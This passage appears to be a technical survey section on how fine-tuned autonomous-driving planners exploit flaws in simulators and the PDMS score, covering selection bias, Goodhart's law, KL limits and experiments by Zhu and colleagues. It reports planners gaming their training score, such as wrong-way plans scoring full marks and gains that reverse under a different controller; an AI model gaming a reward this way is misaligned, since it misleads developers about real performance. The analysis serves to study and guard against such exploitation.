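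A mixture can also introduce its own faults. IDM vehicles keep to the lane centre and recorded ones wander, so a network might learn to tell the two apart and exploit each in turn. Road users who enter the recording late might appear on top of the planner's car if it has left its recorded position, so DriveRL's simulator admits them only while the car is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of that position. This rule may create another loophole. A car more than 5 metres ahead of the recorded human meets no new traffic, so a reward for safe progress gives the planner a reason to get ahead and stay there.

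### Self-play

In self-play, the traffic changes as the planner learns. A planner that learns to gain an advantage by cutting in will soon be cut off itself, because the other vehicle runs the same network. If the vehicle being cut off fails to brake in time, the network is penalized both for cutting in and for failing to brake. Weaknesses in the traffic therefore tend to disappear during training, which cannot happen with IDM or with a frozen traffic model such as Plan-R1's.

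The Xiaomi team also tried this, letting DriveRL's network control up to ten other vehicles in each scene. The best self-play version averaged 93.11 over six nuPlan tests, compared with 93.01 for the ordinary version. The other self-play versions, which added random disturbances or sudden braking during training, scored between 92.2 and 92.4. These results give no sign that self-play helps on nuPlan, though the comparison isn't exact because the self-play planners trained for twice as many updates but with a quarter as many simulated worlds.

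*DriveZero* attributes this to the benchmark, whose reactive vehicles follow IDM, so interacting more naturally does not raise a planner's score. That is plausible, and the team chose the self-play version for its test vehicles. But the scores would be the same if self-play had taught the planner nothing useful about human drivers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test with traffic that behaves more like human drivers than IDM does.

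There is also reason to doubt that self-play alone produces human-like interaction, because copies of one network can settle on conventions that work only among themselves. For example, two copies that meet at a narrow gap might always let the one on the left go first. They would never collide in training, but a human driver who doesn't know the rule might drive on. *DriveZero* cites SPICED, a 2026 project that adds a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play to steer it towards conventions people share.

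GIGAFLOW shows that self-play can at least prepare a planner for traffic other than copies of itself. It scored 93.80 in nuPlan's reactive mode, above PDM-Closed's 92.12 and close to DriveRL's 94.25. This is a lenient test, though, because the IDM vehicles brake for almost anything in front of them.

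## Why optimising against a fixed simulator overstates the gain

Every kind of simulated traffic misjudges some plans. Fine-tuning favours whatever scores highest, whether the score comes from better driving or from an error in the plan's favour. Averaging a planner's results over thousands of scenes therefore doesn't make these errors harmless, even if they lower scores as often as they raise them across all possible plans.

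### Real gain and simulator error

For a planner π, write

**Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π)**

Ĵ(π) is the planner's average score in the simulator. J(π) is the average score its driving would earn in the same situations on real roads, if someone recorded what happened and scored it accurately. The difference, e(π), is the simulator's error for that planner, whether it comes from traffic, scoring, vehicle motion or images. If fine-tuning turns planner π₀ into π₁, the simulated gain is

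**Ĵ(π₁) − Ĵ(π₀) = [J(π₁) − J(π₀)] + [e(π₁) − e(π₀)]**

The simulated gain is the real gain plus the change in simulator error, where the error is the simulated score minus the real score. Simulator exploitation means that training has increased this error. The car may still drive better than before. If the simulated gain is 3 points and the error rises by 2, the real gain is 1 point. If the error rises by 4 points instead, the real score falls by 1 point.

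*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reserves "reward hacking" for the worse case, in which the trained policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) also uses "simulator exploitation" for outright failure. The definition above includes the milder case because published gains are often only a few points.

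An error that is the same for both planners cancels out. It also cancels in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score, so a scorer that took five points off every plan would not affect training. Replay's errors don't cancel, because a false collision lowers the score of the plan that brakes but not that of the plan that keeps going.

### Selection favours lucky errors

Suppose N planners drive equally well, and their simulator errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A developer keeps the planner with the highest score. The chance that all N errors lie below zσ is Φ(z)ᴺ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density, so the winner's expected error is

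**E[max e] = σ · ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz**

The top score among equally good planners overstates that planner's quality by an average of 1.54σ for 10 planners, 2.51σ for 100 and 3.24σ for 1,000. If σ is one PDMS point, the highest-scoring of 100 such planners appears about 2.5 points better than it is.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest case, in which the highest estimate among three equally good options exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

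The errors need not be normal. If they average zero over the simulators that engineers might have built, then

**E[max Ĵ(π)] ≥ max E[Ĵ(π)] = max J(π)**

In each possible simulator, the top score is at least as high as the score of the planner that is really best, so the same is true of the two scores averaged over simulators. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls the difference between these averages, which is never negative, the simulation optimisation bias.

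That result is an average over simulators, but a developer usually has only one. A weaker result holds for any single simulator. Let π̂ be the planner with the highest simulated score and π\* the one that drives best in reality. Then Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π\*) and J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*), so e(π̂) ≥ e(π\*). The error raises the score of π̂ at least as much as it raises the score of π\*.

Neither result proves that a particular gain over the starting planner is too high. Replay may even have understated the gain of Waymo's combined planner.

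Real differences between planners reduce the overstatement. Suppose the planners' real values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ and independently of the errors. Then a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average planner is expected to be real. If τ equals σ, the winner among 100 planners leads by about 3.5σ on average, and half of that lead is real. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to some of their published figures, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart.

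Fine-tuning makes thousands of small changes to one network rather than choosing among N separate planners, so the formula has no obvious N. The simulator's scoring errors also often have a pattern. If driving further than the human regularly earns undeserved points, each update can push the planner further in that direction, and the error in its score can grow well beyond what luck alone would produce.

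### Other reasons why a planner disappoints

A planner can do worse on the road than in simulation for other reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Problem | Score on new scenes in the same simulator | Would more training scenes help? | Would a perfect simulator help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the training scenes | Falls | Yes | No |
| Badly chosen reward | Stays high | No | No |
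| Ordinary distribution shift | Stays high if the new scenes resemble the old ones | Yes, if they include the unfamiliar conditions | No |
| Simulator exploitation | Stays high | No | Yes |

ReCogDrive's worse compliance with the direction of traffic is an example of a badly chosen reward, since PDMS would not have measured it in a perfect simulator either. Distribution shift can affect a planner that has never trained on a reward. For example, an imitation-trained planner may drive badly in snow because its recordings contain none.

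Researchers usually check a fine-tuned planner on held-out scenes, such as the 12,000 in navtest. A high score there is good evidence against overfitting but no evidence against simulator exploitation, because the held-out scenes run in the same simulator and share its errors. For example, a replayed driver ignores the car's brake lights in both the training and test scenes. Adding test scenes therefore makes the estimate of Ĵ(π) more precise without providing any information about e(π).

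### How large the error can be

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits the error of a simulator that is nearly right everywhere. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out its assumptions. The simulator and the real world share the same states and actions. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one. In every state and for every policy, the simulator's expected reward is within ε of the real one, and the simulator puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. The two total discounted rewards then differ by at most

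**ε / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)²**

For a simulator with perfect rewards, a discount of 0.99 and a transition error δ of 0.01, the lemma bounds the error at 99. The largest possible total discounted reward is 100, so the lemma rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr prove the tightest possible bound under these assumptions, and it still allows an error of 49.7.

Over H undiscounted steps, the transition part of the older bound is δH(H − 1)/2. With δ = 0.01 and eight steps, as in a NAVSIM plan with half-second steps, this is 0.28 out of a possible 8, and the sharper version gives 0.27. The loss from training can be twice as large, because the simulator might overrate the planner that training selects and underrate the best one.

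PDMS is not a sum of per-step rewards, since one collision can set the whole score to zero, but a similar argument applies. If each of eight steps goes wrong with a probability of at most 0.01, the chance that at least one does is at most 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 per cent. The average PDMS can therefore be wrong by up to 7.7 points out of 100, which is more than ReCogDrive gained from fine-tuning.

Replay is far from meeting the lemma's assumptions. In the earlier braking example, after two seconds the replayed follower is 1 metre from where a real driver would be. Under the lemma, any wrong position counts as completely wrong, so δ in that state is near 1. Dann and colleagues suggest that simulators of continuous motion should use a measure that treats small displacements as small errors.

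*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that fits replay better. It splits the error into the simulator's error on the behaviour that produced its data and the distance between that behaviour and the new policy. For replay the first part is zero, so only the distance contributes to the error.

More recordings of the same kind would not fix this. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that always sells out, whose sales records can't show whether more stock would also have sold. Similarly, recordings of drivers who never force a merge can't show how other drivers would respond to one. Testing this on a public road would be dangerous.

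Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator with 99 per cent average accuracy can still get one crucial transition wrong, and a policy can learn to reach that transition repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against a policy optimised to find the largest gap between simulated and real value. In their continuous-control experiments, this cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Applying the method to traffic would require data on how people respond to the plans in question.

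### Short plans

The transition bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With a transition error of 0.01, the bound is 3.5 per cent of the maximum reward over eight steps and 1.5 per cent over four. Errors have less time to build up in a shorter plan, and the planner has less opportunity to exploit them.

Experiments outside driving support this. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues found that when a model is learned from limited data, planning over a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) trained a hopping robot on short runs in a learned model. The policy's returns in the model closely tracked its returns in the environment the model imitated, so the policy was probably not exploiting the model. Runs of 200 steps produced worse policies, although the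 model was still accurate at that length.

A four-second horizon leaves out later consequences, including much of the interaction between road users. Two drivers at a narrow gap, for example, may need longer than that to settle who goes first.

### Goodhart's law

The broader principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

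Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect described above. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the planner with the highest score also selects for favourable noise. If the planners differ in true quality, the winner is still better than average, but by less than its score suggests.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads into situations where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a fine-tuned planner may drive further ahead of its recorded position than any planner Cao and colleagues compared, so the correlation they found between single-plan and replanning scores is weak evidence about such a planner. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, which statistical correction can largely address.

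Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it a good indicator of the goal. Gentle braking often accompanies safe driving because attentive drivers see hazards early, but rewarding a planner for gentle braking doesn't make it detect hazards any earlier.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. For example, a public leaderboard gives developers a reason to tune their planners to PDMS, regardless of what the organisers wanted that score to measure.

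The harm from optimising against a flawed reward depends on how extreme its errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the distribution of rare, very large errors determines whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if huge errors are common enough, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy and no real improvement. This extreme case can't occur with PDMS, which can't exceed 1, but it might with a learned reward that has no upper limit.

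### What a KL limit guarantees

Pinsker's inequality converts the KL divergence between a fine-tuned planner and its imitation-trained starting point into a limit on how much the average score can change. For any score R between 0 and 1,

**|E_π[R] − E_ref[R]| ≤ √(KL / 2)**

Mroueh (2024) uses this inequality in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* to explain why gains in bounded rewards grow at most with the square root of the divergence. The inequality involves only the planner's probabilities, so for a single plan it applies to both the real and simulated scores, however bad the simulator is.

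| KL divergence | Largest possible change in real score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 point |
| 0.005 | 5 points |
| 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.37 | 43 points |

Because the limit applies to gains as well as losses, a developer who wants to guarantee a real loss of no more than one point must also give up any real gain above one point. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) draws the same conclusion about true reward when a model picks the best of several samples.

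A penalty is looser than a fixed limit. If training improves the penalised objective, the divergence can be as large as the simulated gain divided by β. If β is 0.1, a simulated gain of 4 points allows a divergence of up to 0.4, and so a real change of up to 45 points.

The KL penalty is particularly weak against rare crashes. Suppose the probability of a crashing plan rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent and the other plans keep their relative probabilities. The divergence is 0.014, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.14 PDMS points. If the simulator misses those crashes, a tiny scoring error elsewhere in the plan's favour is enough to offset the penalty for this tenfold increase.

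Repeated replanning weakens the guarantee further, because the divergences of successive plans add up. A divergence of 0.002 limits the change for one plan to about 3 points. Over a 15-second drive with 150 plans, the total divergence is 0.3 and the limit rises to 39 points. The guarantee also holds on the road only if the planner stays that close to its starting point in the situations it meets there.

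Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action. They prove that penalising only changes in its choices can't guarantee an improvement over long runs, although the two penalties are equivalent when the policy acts only once. In one of their tests, automated cars trained to raise average traffic speed blocked motorway on-ramps, and the true reward, based on total commuting time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. Training with a KL penalty on actions instead raised it to −1,330, and training with their preferred penalty raised it to −1,150. In an insulin-dosing task, their penalty improved on the starting policy but the KL penalty did not. These results use the best penalty strength found for each method, which a developer could not identify without access to the true reward.

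### Early stopping, varied simulators and pessimism

Another remedy is to stop optimising before the errors outweigh the gains. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) represents a policy as a list η of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The directions of the true reward and the training reward differ by an angle θ.

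If the angle between the training reward and the true reward could be as large as θ, training should stop when the training reward gained per unit of change in η falls below sin θ times its maximum. For θ = 30 degrees, that is half the maximum. Beyond this point the true reward might start to fall, because at least one reward function within 30 degrees of the training reward would.

The guarantee requires an upper limit on θ. If the real angle exceeds that limit, training may continue too long. The guarantee also assumes that the rewards are wrong but the simulated world behaves like the real one, which replayed traffic does not. If the rate of gain also declines steadily during training, the stopping rule finds the best point on the path. Otherwise, it may stop too soon, but it still prevents a fall.

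In small artificial environments, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. Their stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Driving researchers usually use a simpler stopping rule. For example, Harmel and colleagues kept the version with the fewest failures in replayed test runs. This can prevent overfitting, but it doesn't show when to stop if the score is rising because of simulator errors.

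Training in several different simulators reduces the errors themselves. If the errors are independent between simulators, averaging over ten divides their standard deviation by √10, so the expected excess of the best of 100 planners falls from 2.51σ to 0.79σ. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected top score falls as the number of simulators grows, and they stop training once an estimate of the remaining gap is small enough. Their policies balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart in the real world without further training.

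*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces the idea to work in the 1990s, including Jakobi's hypothesis that controllers that succeed reliably amid enough simulated noise will work in reality, however inaccurate the simulation is. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) is more cautious. It proves that the loss per step shrinks towards zero over long runs if the set of simulators is finite or sufficiently smooth and includes one that matches the real world. Real drivers make mistakes, so varying the reaction times of simulated drivers doesn't meet this last condition if the simulated drivers never make any.

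Pessimism also uses several simulators but gives more weight to the bad outcomes. Suppose three simulators score a plan to drive around a parked van at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, and all three score waiting at 0.70. Driving around has the higher average, 0.75, but its worst score is 0.40, so a planner that chooses by the worst case waits. This prevents a dangerous manoeuvre if the third simulator is accurate, but if that simulator is wrong, the car waits behind the van for no reason.

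Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply this to rewards in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train a policy to perform well under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the training reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across five environments. But the correlation does not constrain the true reward in situations that the starting policy never reaches, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. A fully pessimistic planner would avoid all of those situations, including any that are safer than what human drivers do.

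Pessimism also depends on the simulators disagreeing. If they all allow a following vehicle to brake at 55 metres per second squared, pulling out in front of it scores well even in the worst case.

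## Flaws in scoring and vehicle motion that fine-tuning exploits

A driving simulator can get scoring and vehicle motion wrong, as well as traffic. NAVSIM's score leaves out some kinds of bad driving, which threatens the argument's third premise, that the score still tracks safety after training has optimised it. NAVSIM's execution interface also alters a plan before scoring it. If a real car would alter the plan differently, the fourth premise, that simulated motion matches real motion, fails.

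Zhu and colleagues, from the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs, tested both premises without training any planners. They compared released planners before and after optimisation and measured what changed besides the score. They also edited individual plans to see which edits changed the score.

Four of their comparisons involve reward fine-tuning of a single network: Qwen-Drive, NoRD and two sizes of ReCogDrive. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Qwen-Drive, a planner from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its reward gives progress more weight than PDMS does and adds a bonus for staying close to the human driver's trajectory. NoRD's reward is PDMS, but its plans come from a fixed vocabulary derived from human driving.

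In Zhu and colleagues' notation, a plan u becomes a score in four steps:

**score(u) = G(h(m(T(u))))**

T is the execution interface, which turns the plan into motion. The function m measures that motion, h converts each measurement into a subscore, and G combines the subscores. A worse plan gets the same score as a better one if any of these steps removes the difference between them.

### Wrong-way driving at full marks

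NAVSIM's software checks whether the car drives against the direction of traffic, but PDMS gives the result zero weight. Zhu and colleagues built pairs of plans with identical speeds. One plan followed the route, and the other ran 1.75 or 3.5 metres to the side, on the wrong side of the road. They kept 42 pairs in which neither plan caused a collision or left the road, both made nearly equal progress, and the time-to-collision and comfort subscores matched. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic. The mean PDMS of the wrong-way and correct plans differed by 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If PDMS multiplied the score by a direction penalty, as it does for collisions, the wrong-way plans would have scored 0.80 lower.

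The collision and time-to-collision terms in PDMS can still penalise wrong-way driving when an oncoming vehicle is close, but PDMS has no penalty for entering an empty oncoming lane just before a blind bend.

Even with this omission, a planner has an incentive to enter the wrong lane only if doing so gains points on other metrics, for instance by getting past a parked van sooner. After fine-tuning, direction compliance fell in both sizes of ReCogDrive but rose from 0.946 to 0.963 in NoRD.

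### Limits that almost nothing exceeds

PDMS scores comfort only as a pass or a fail. Accelerating at 0.5 or 2.3 metres per second squared passes equally, because the limit is 2.4. Zhu and colleagues found that plans failed the comfort test in 410 of 291,504 evaluations on navtest, or 0.14 per cent. One of the test's six checks can never fail, because the vehicle model's lateral acceleration is always zero. Comfort has a weight of 2 out of 12 in PDMS, so nearly every plan that avoids the penalties receives the same sixth of a point for it.

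*NAVSIM* attributes the planners' near-perfect comfort scores to smooth driving learned from humans, but generous comfort limits explain at least part of the result. For two versions of DiffusionDrive and for human drivers, the measurement closest to its limit in each scene averaged only about a third of that limit. The generous limits also explain why Plan-R1's comfort subscore barely changed when its jerk rose after fine-tuning.

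Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a plan zigzags. If θᵢ is the direction of the plan's i-th half-second segment, then

**heading jitter = Σ |θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁|**

A straight line and a steady turn both have zero jitter. A plan of eight segments that point alternately 4 degrees left and 4 degrees right has a jitter of about 1.7 radians. The measure is less meaningful for very short plans, where a few centimetres can change a segment's direction completely.

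The second version of DiffusionDrive, which adds reinforcement learning, proposes 800 plans per scene. In 274 of the 450 scenes in navhard, NAVSIM's harder test set, plans with different amounts of jitter tied for the highest PDMS. The ties contained about 147 plans on average, with jitter ranging from roughly 0.4 to 7.3 radians. Training on PDMS therefore does not favor the smoother plans in a tie.

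Pass-or-fail terms also mean that small changes can make the score jump. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveTTO*, give an example where two requested endpoints 5 centimetres apart lead to plans that score 100 and 0. Such jumps affect a small but important share of scenes. When *GWMDriveVLA* sampled six plans per scene from one planner, the scores differed by at least 50 points in 1.26 per cent of navtest scenes.

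High-scoring plans often lie close to these edges. Li and colleagues observed this with FlowR2A, a planner that takes a target score as an input. Raising the target made its driving worse, because the model produced aggressive plans that gained progress by breaking the safety constraints. They fixed this partly by replacing two pass-or-fail labels with values for each time step.

Fine-tuning moves a planner some distance from an edge, since any sampled plan that crosses it scores zero. But the planner only needs enough margin to cover the random variation in its sampled plans. Passing a kerb at 50 centimetres instead of 5 does not raise PDMS, although a real car needs room for errors in its map, sensors and steering.

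### Faults that the controller smooths away

NAVSIM scores the motion that its tracking controller produces, which can be much smoother than the plan. To test this, Zhu and colleagues first smoothed the plans by replacing each waypoint except the first and last with the average of itself and its two neighbours. They left the planned headings unchanged. For DiffusionDrive's second version, this removed 70 per cent of the heading jitter on navhard and 74 per cent on the 288 hard scenes from *World Engine*. The mean PDMS changed by −0.003 on navhard and +0.007 on the *World Engine* scenes, neither distinguishable from zero.

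Fine-tuning also widened the gap between planned and simulated acceleration. The average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the peak in the simulated motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Qwen-Drive's planned peak rose from 0.67 to 1.65, while its simulated peak fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28.

Smoothing rough plans is a legitimate part of a controller's job, and real cars have controllers too. However, the safety of a rough plan depends on the controller that carries it out, and PDMS doesn't distinguish rough plans from plans that need no smoothing.

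The table compares ReCogDrive-2B with NoRD on navtest. Higher values are better in the first three rows and lower values in the last three.

| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B before | ReCogDrive-2B after | NoRD before | NoRD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Driving direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
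| Largest waypoint shift under smoothing (m) | 0.105 | 0.288 | 0.157 | 0.126 |
| Largest gap between plan and simulated motion (m) | 0.575 | 0.893 | 0.743 | 0.745 |

ReCogDrive-2B got worse on every measure except PDMS, the one it was trained on. NoRD improved on every measure except the last, which hardly changed, so optimising PDMS doesn't have to make plans rougher. Zhu and colleagues suggest that NoRD's fixed vocabulary may have protected it. NoRD also had more room for real improvement, since its PDMS even after fine-tuning was below ReCogDrive-2B's starting score. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a fixed vocabulary would still help at higher scores.

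The progress subscore can rise because plans become safer, even if they do not go farther. NoRD's rose by nine points, although its plans became 0.66 metres shorter on average. PDMS gives no credit for progress to a plan that hits another road user or leaves the road, and the share of NoRD's plans that received credit rose from 81.7 to 92.3 per cent. Among those plans, progress stayed at 0.85, so the gain came from safety. As much as half of ReCogDrive's 5.4-point rise in progress could have the same cause, because the share of its plans that stayed on the road rose by three points.

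### The same planners with and without a controller

If a fine-tuned planner relies on the controller's smoothing, its gains might disappear when something else carries out its plans. Zhu and colleagues tested this with two execution interfaces on the 288 *World Engine* scenes, using rendered images and replayed traffic. The planners replanned every half second for four seconds.

With tracking, NAVSIM's controller and bicycle model follow each plan for half a second, and the planner receives the resulting position and speed. With playback, the simulator puts the car exactly at the plan's half-second position, at the speed implied by the plan. Each planner's first plan was identical under both interfaces, so the results differ only because of execution and its effect on later plans. The table gives the mean PDMS of the completed drives.

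| Planner | Tracking: before | Tracking: after | Change | Playback: before | Playback: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 | 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 | 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 | 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 | 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 | 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 | 0.672 | +0.156 |

For three of the four planners, fine-tuning improved results with tracking but worsened them with playback, and all of these changes are well outside the statistical error. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with tracking but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

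The tracking results show that gains from single-plan scoring can persist under repeated replanning, at least with the controller used in training. *World Engine* found much less benefit from training on recorded scenes. Its released software uses playback by default, so the execution interface may partly explain this.

The playback losses don't depend on replayed traffic. In earlier playback runs with reactive vehicles, fine-tuning still lowered ReCogDrive-2B's score by 0.25 and Qwen-Drive's by 0.36.

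### How Qwen-Drive speeds up while planning to slow down

Qwen-Drive's road departures under playback follow a pattern that is visible only across successive plans. For example, its first plan might have the car travelling at 8 metres per second after half a second and at 7 after one second. Half a second later, the car is travelling at 8, but a new plan has it reaching 9.2 at the one-second mark. The new plan raises the speed for that moment by 2.2, which outweighs the planned slowdown of 1, so the car speeds up by 1.2. If every new plan does this, the car keeps accelerating even though each plan includes a slowdown.

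Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in the earlier runs with replayed traffic. In 83 per cent of the fine-tuned planner's plans, the car slowed down between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan revised the speed upwards by 2.2 metres per second on average. In 196 of 287 scenes, all seven revisions were upward, compared with one scene for the imitation-trained version. In one of the 196 drives, the car approached a junction at 18 kilometres per hour, reached 62 within four seconds and left the road. The imitation-trained version stopped at first, then continued to the junction and stayed on the road.

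The controller reduces these revisions but doesn't eliminate them. In the 288-scene comparison, they averaged +2.17 metres per second with playback and +0.58 with tracking. The imitation-trained version's revisions were slightly negative under both interfaces.

The effect depends on replanning. When the researchers had the fine-tuned Qwen-Drive keep its first plan for the whole drive, switching from tracking to playback changed its score by only −0.005. Scoring a single plan with playback would therefore not have revealed the problem.

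Fine-tuning may have taught the planner to request more speed than it needs because the controller delivers only part of each request, which would fit these results. Playback delivers all of it, so the next plan starts from a higher speed and requests more again. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that tracking may suppress variations whose consequences appear under playback, but they did not isolate the cause. Qwen-Drive's simulated motion followed its plans more closely after fine-tuning, with the largest gap falling from 0.61 to 0.56 metres, which counts against a simple version of the excess-speed explanation. Fine-tuning the same planner with playback in the training simulator would be a more direct test.

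The results show that a gain of 14 to 22 points from fine-tuning can turn into a larger loss when only the execution interface changes, so a developer who installs a fine-tuned planner in a car with a different controller can't assume that the gain will carry over. They don't show that fine-tuned planners would leave real roads more often, because neither interface fully reproduces a real car's motion. Playback can change the car's speed in ways that no engine or brakes could, and the bicycle model leaves out tyre slip. The scenes are also short and unusually hard.

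### Searching for a high score while driving

Run-time search can also exploit flaws in a score. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOAD, which uses a learned scoring network to search for plans better than any the planner proposed.

TOAD starts from the planner's chosen plan, expressed as a series of accelerations and turning rates. It draws 64 random variations, scores them with the network, and keeps the best eight. It draws the next round's variations around those eight, and normally stops after five rounds. Penalties discourage uncomfortable plans, as well as plans far from the original, where the network's predictions are less reliable. TOAD keeps the original plan if the search finds nothing with a higher predicted score.

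The result depends heavily on the scoring network. For the planner DrivoR, searching with its own scorer raised the extended NAVSIM score from 54.6 to 56.3. Searching with a scorer trained only on a fixed list of trajectories lowered it to 24.7, because the search found plans that this scorer overrated. Even with the better scorer, another planner's true score peaked after five rounds and then declined. Removing the penalty for distance from the original plan lowered the score by more than four points.

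Predicting PDMS more accurately doesn't make up for what PDMS leaves out. Zhu and colleagues tracked the plan with the highest predicted PDMS through each round of TOAD's search. After one round, its true PDMS had risen by 0.008, but its direction compliance had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's penalties limited this drop. After ten rounds, the plans TOAD selected had a direction compliance of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the plans with the highest predicted PDMS.

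Unlike three of the four fine-tuned planners, TOAD improved results under both execution interfaces, by 0.073 with tracking and 0.093 with playback. On navtest it raised DrivoR's PDMS by only 0.001, which Zhu and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. A planner's gain on the standard benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its gain in these harder drives, and can overstate or understate it.

Newer search methods use two scorers to guard against scoring errors. Rao and colleagues found that adding more candidate plans improved the best plan available but worsened the plan a single scorer picked, which is the selection effect described in the previous section. Their method accepts its final changes only if two separately trained scorers both predict an improvement. The share of navtest scenes with a score of zero fell from 1.63 to 1.13 per cent, and one configuration reached a PDMS of 95.5,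 above the human drivers' 94.8. But both scorers learned to predict benchmark scores, so their agreement does not protect against omissions in the score itself.

### Replacing pass-or-fail comfort

One way to fix the comfort subscore is to make it continuous, so that smoother driving always scores higher. Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous versions on existing plans from both versions of DiffusionDrive. The strictest takes the largest fraction of any comfort limit that the car reached and subtracts it from 1, so a car that reaches 40 per cent of its jerk limit and a smaller percentage of every other limit scores 0.6.

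DiffusionDrive's second version stayed ahead of the first under all three versions of the score. The strictest reduced its lead to 65 per cent of the original on navhard and 75 per cent on the *World Engine* scenes, while the other two kept between 83 and 98 per cent. Continuous scoring therefore recovers some of the hidden difference, but it still measures motion after the controller has smoothed it, whereas a comfort score for the plan itself would respond to zigzags directly. These tests only rescored existing plans, and a planner trained on a continuous comfort score might produce different ones.

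### NAVSIM's extended score

NAVSIM's second version addresses the omissions directly. Cao and colleagues added four subscores to PDMS and replaced its comfort term:

**EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16**

- **DDC** (driving direction compliance) is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres against the traffic within any one second, 0.5 if it travels between 2 and 6 metres, and otherwise 0. Intersections don't count.
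- **TLC** (traffic light compliance) is 0 if the car violates a traffic light, and otherwise 1.
- **LK** (lane keeping) is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds outside intersections, and otherwise 1.
- **HC** (history comfort) applies the old comfort limits to the car's recorded past and simulated future together, so a jolt at the start of the plan counts.
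- **EC** (extended comfort) compares the simulated motion from two consecutive plans over the time they share. It is 0 if their accelerations, jerks or turning motions differ too much, and otherwise 1.

The score also ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene. This avoids penalising a car for briefly crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide real failures, since human driving isn't always safe.

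Adding an omitted behaviour to the score seems to protect that behaviour. When TOAD searched with an objective that included driving direction, direction compliance rose slightly instead of falling. This comparison used a different version of the scorer with different weights, so the added term may not be the only reason.

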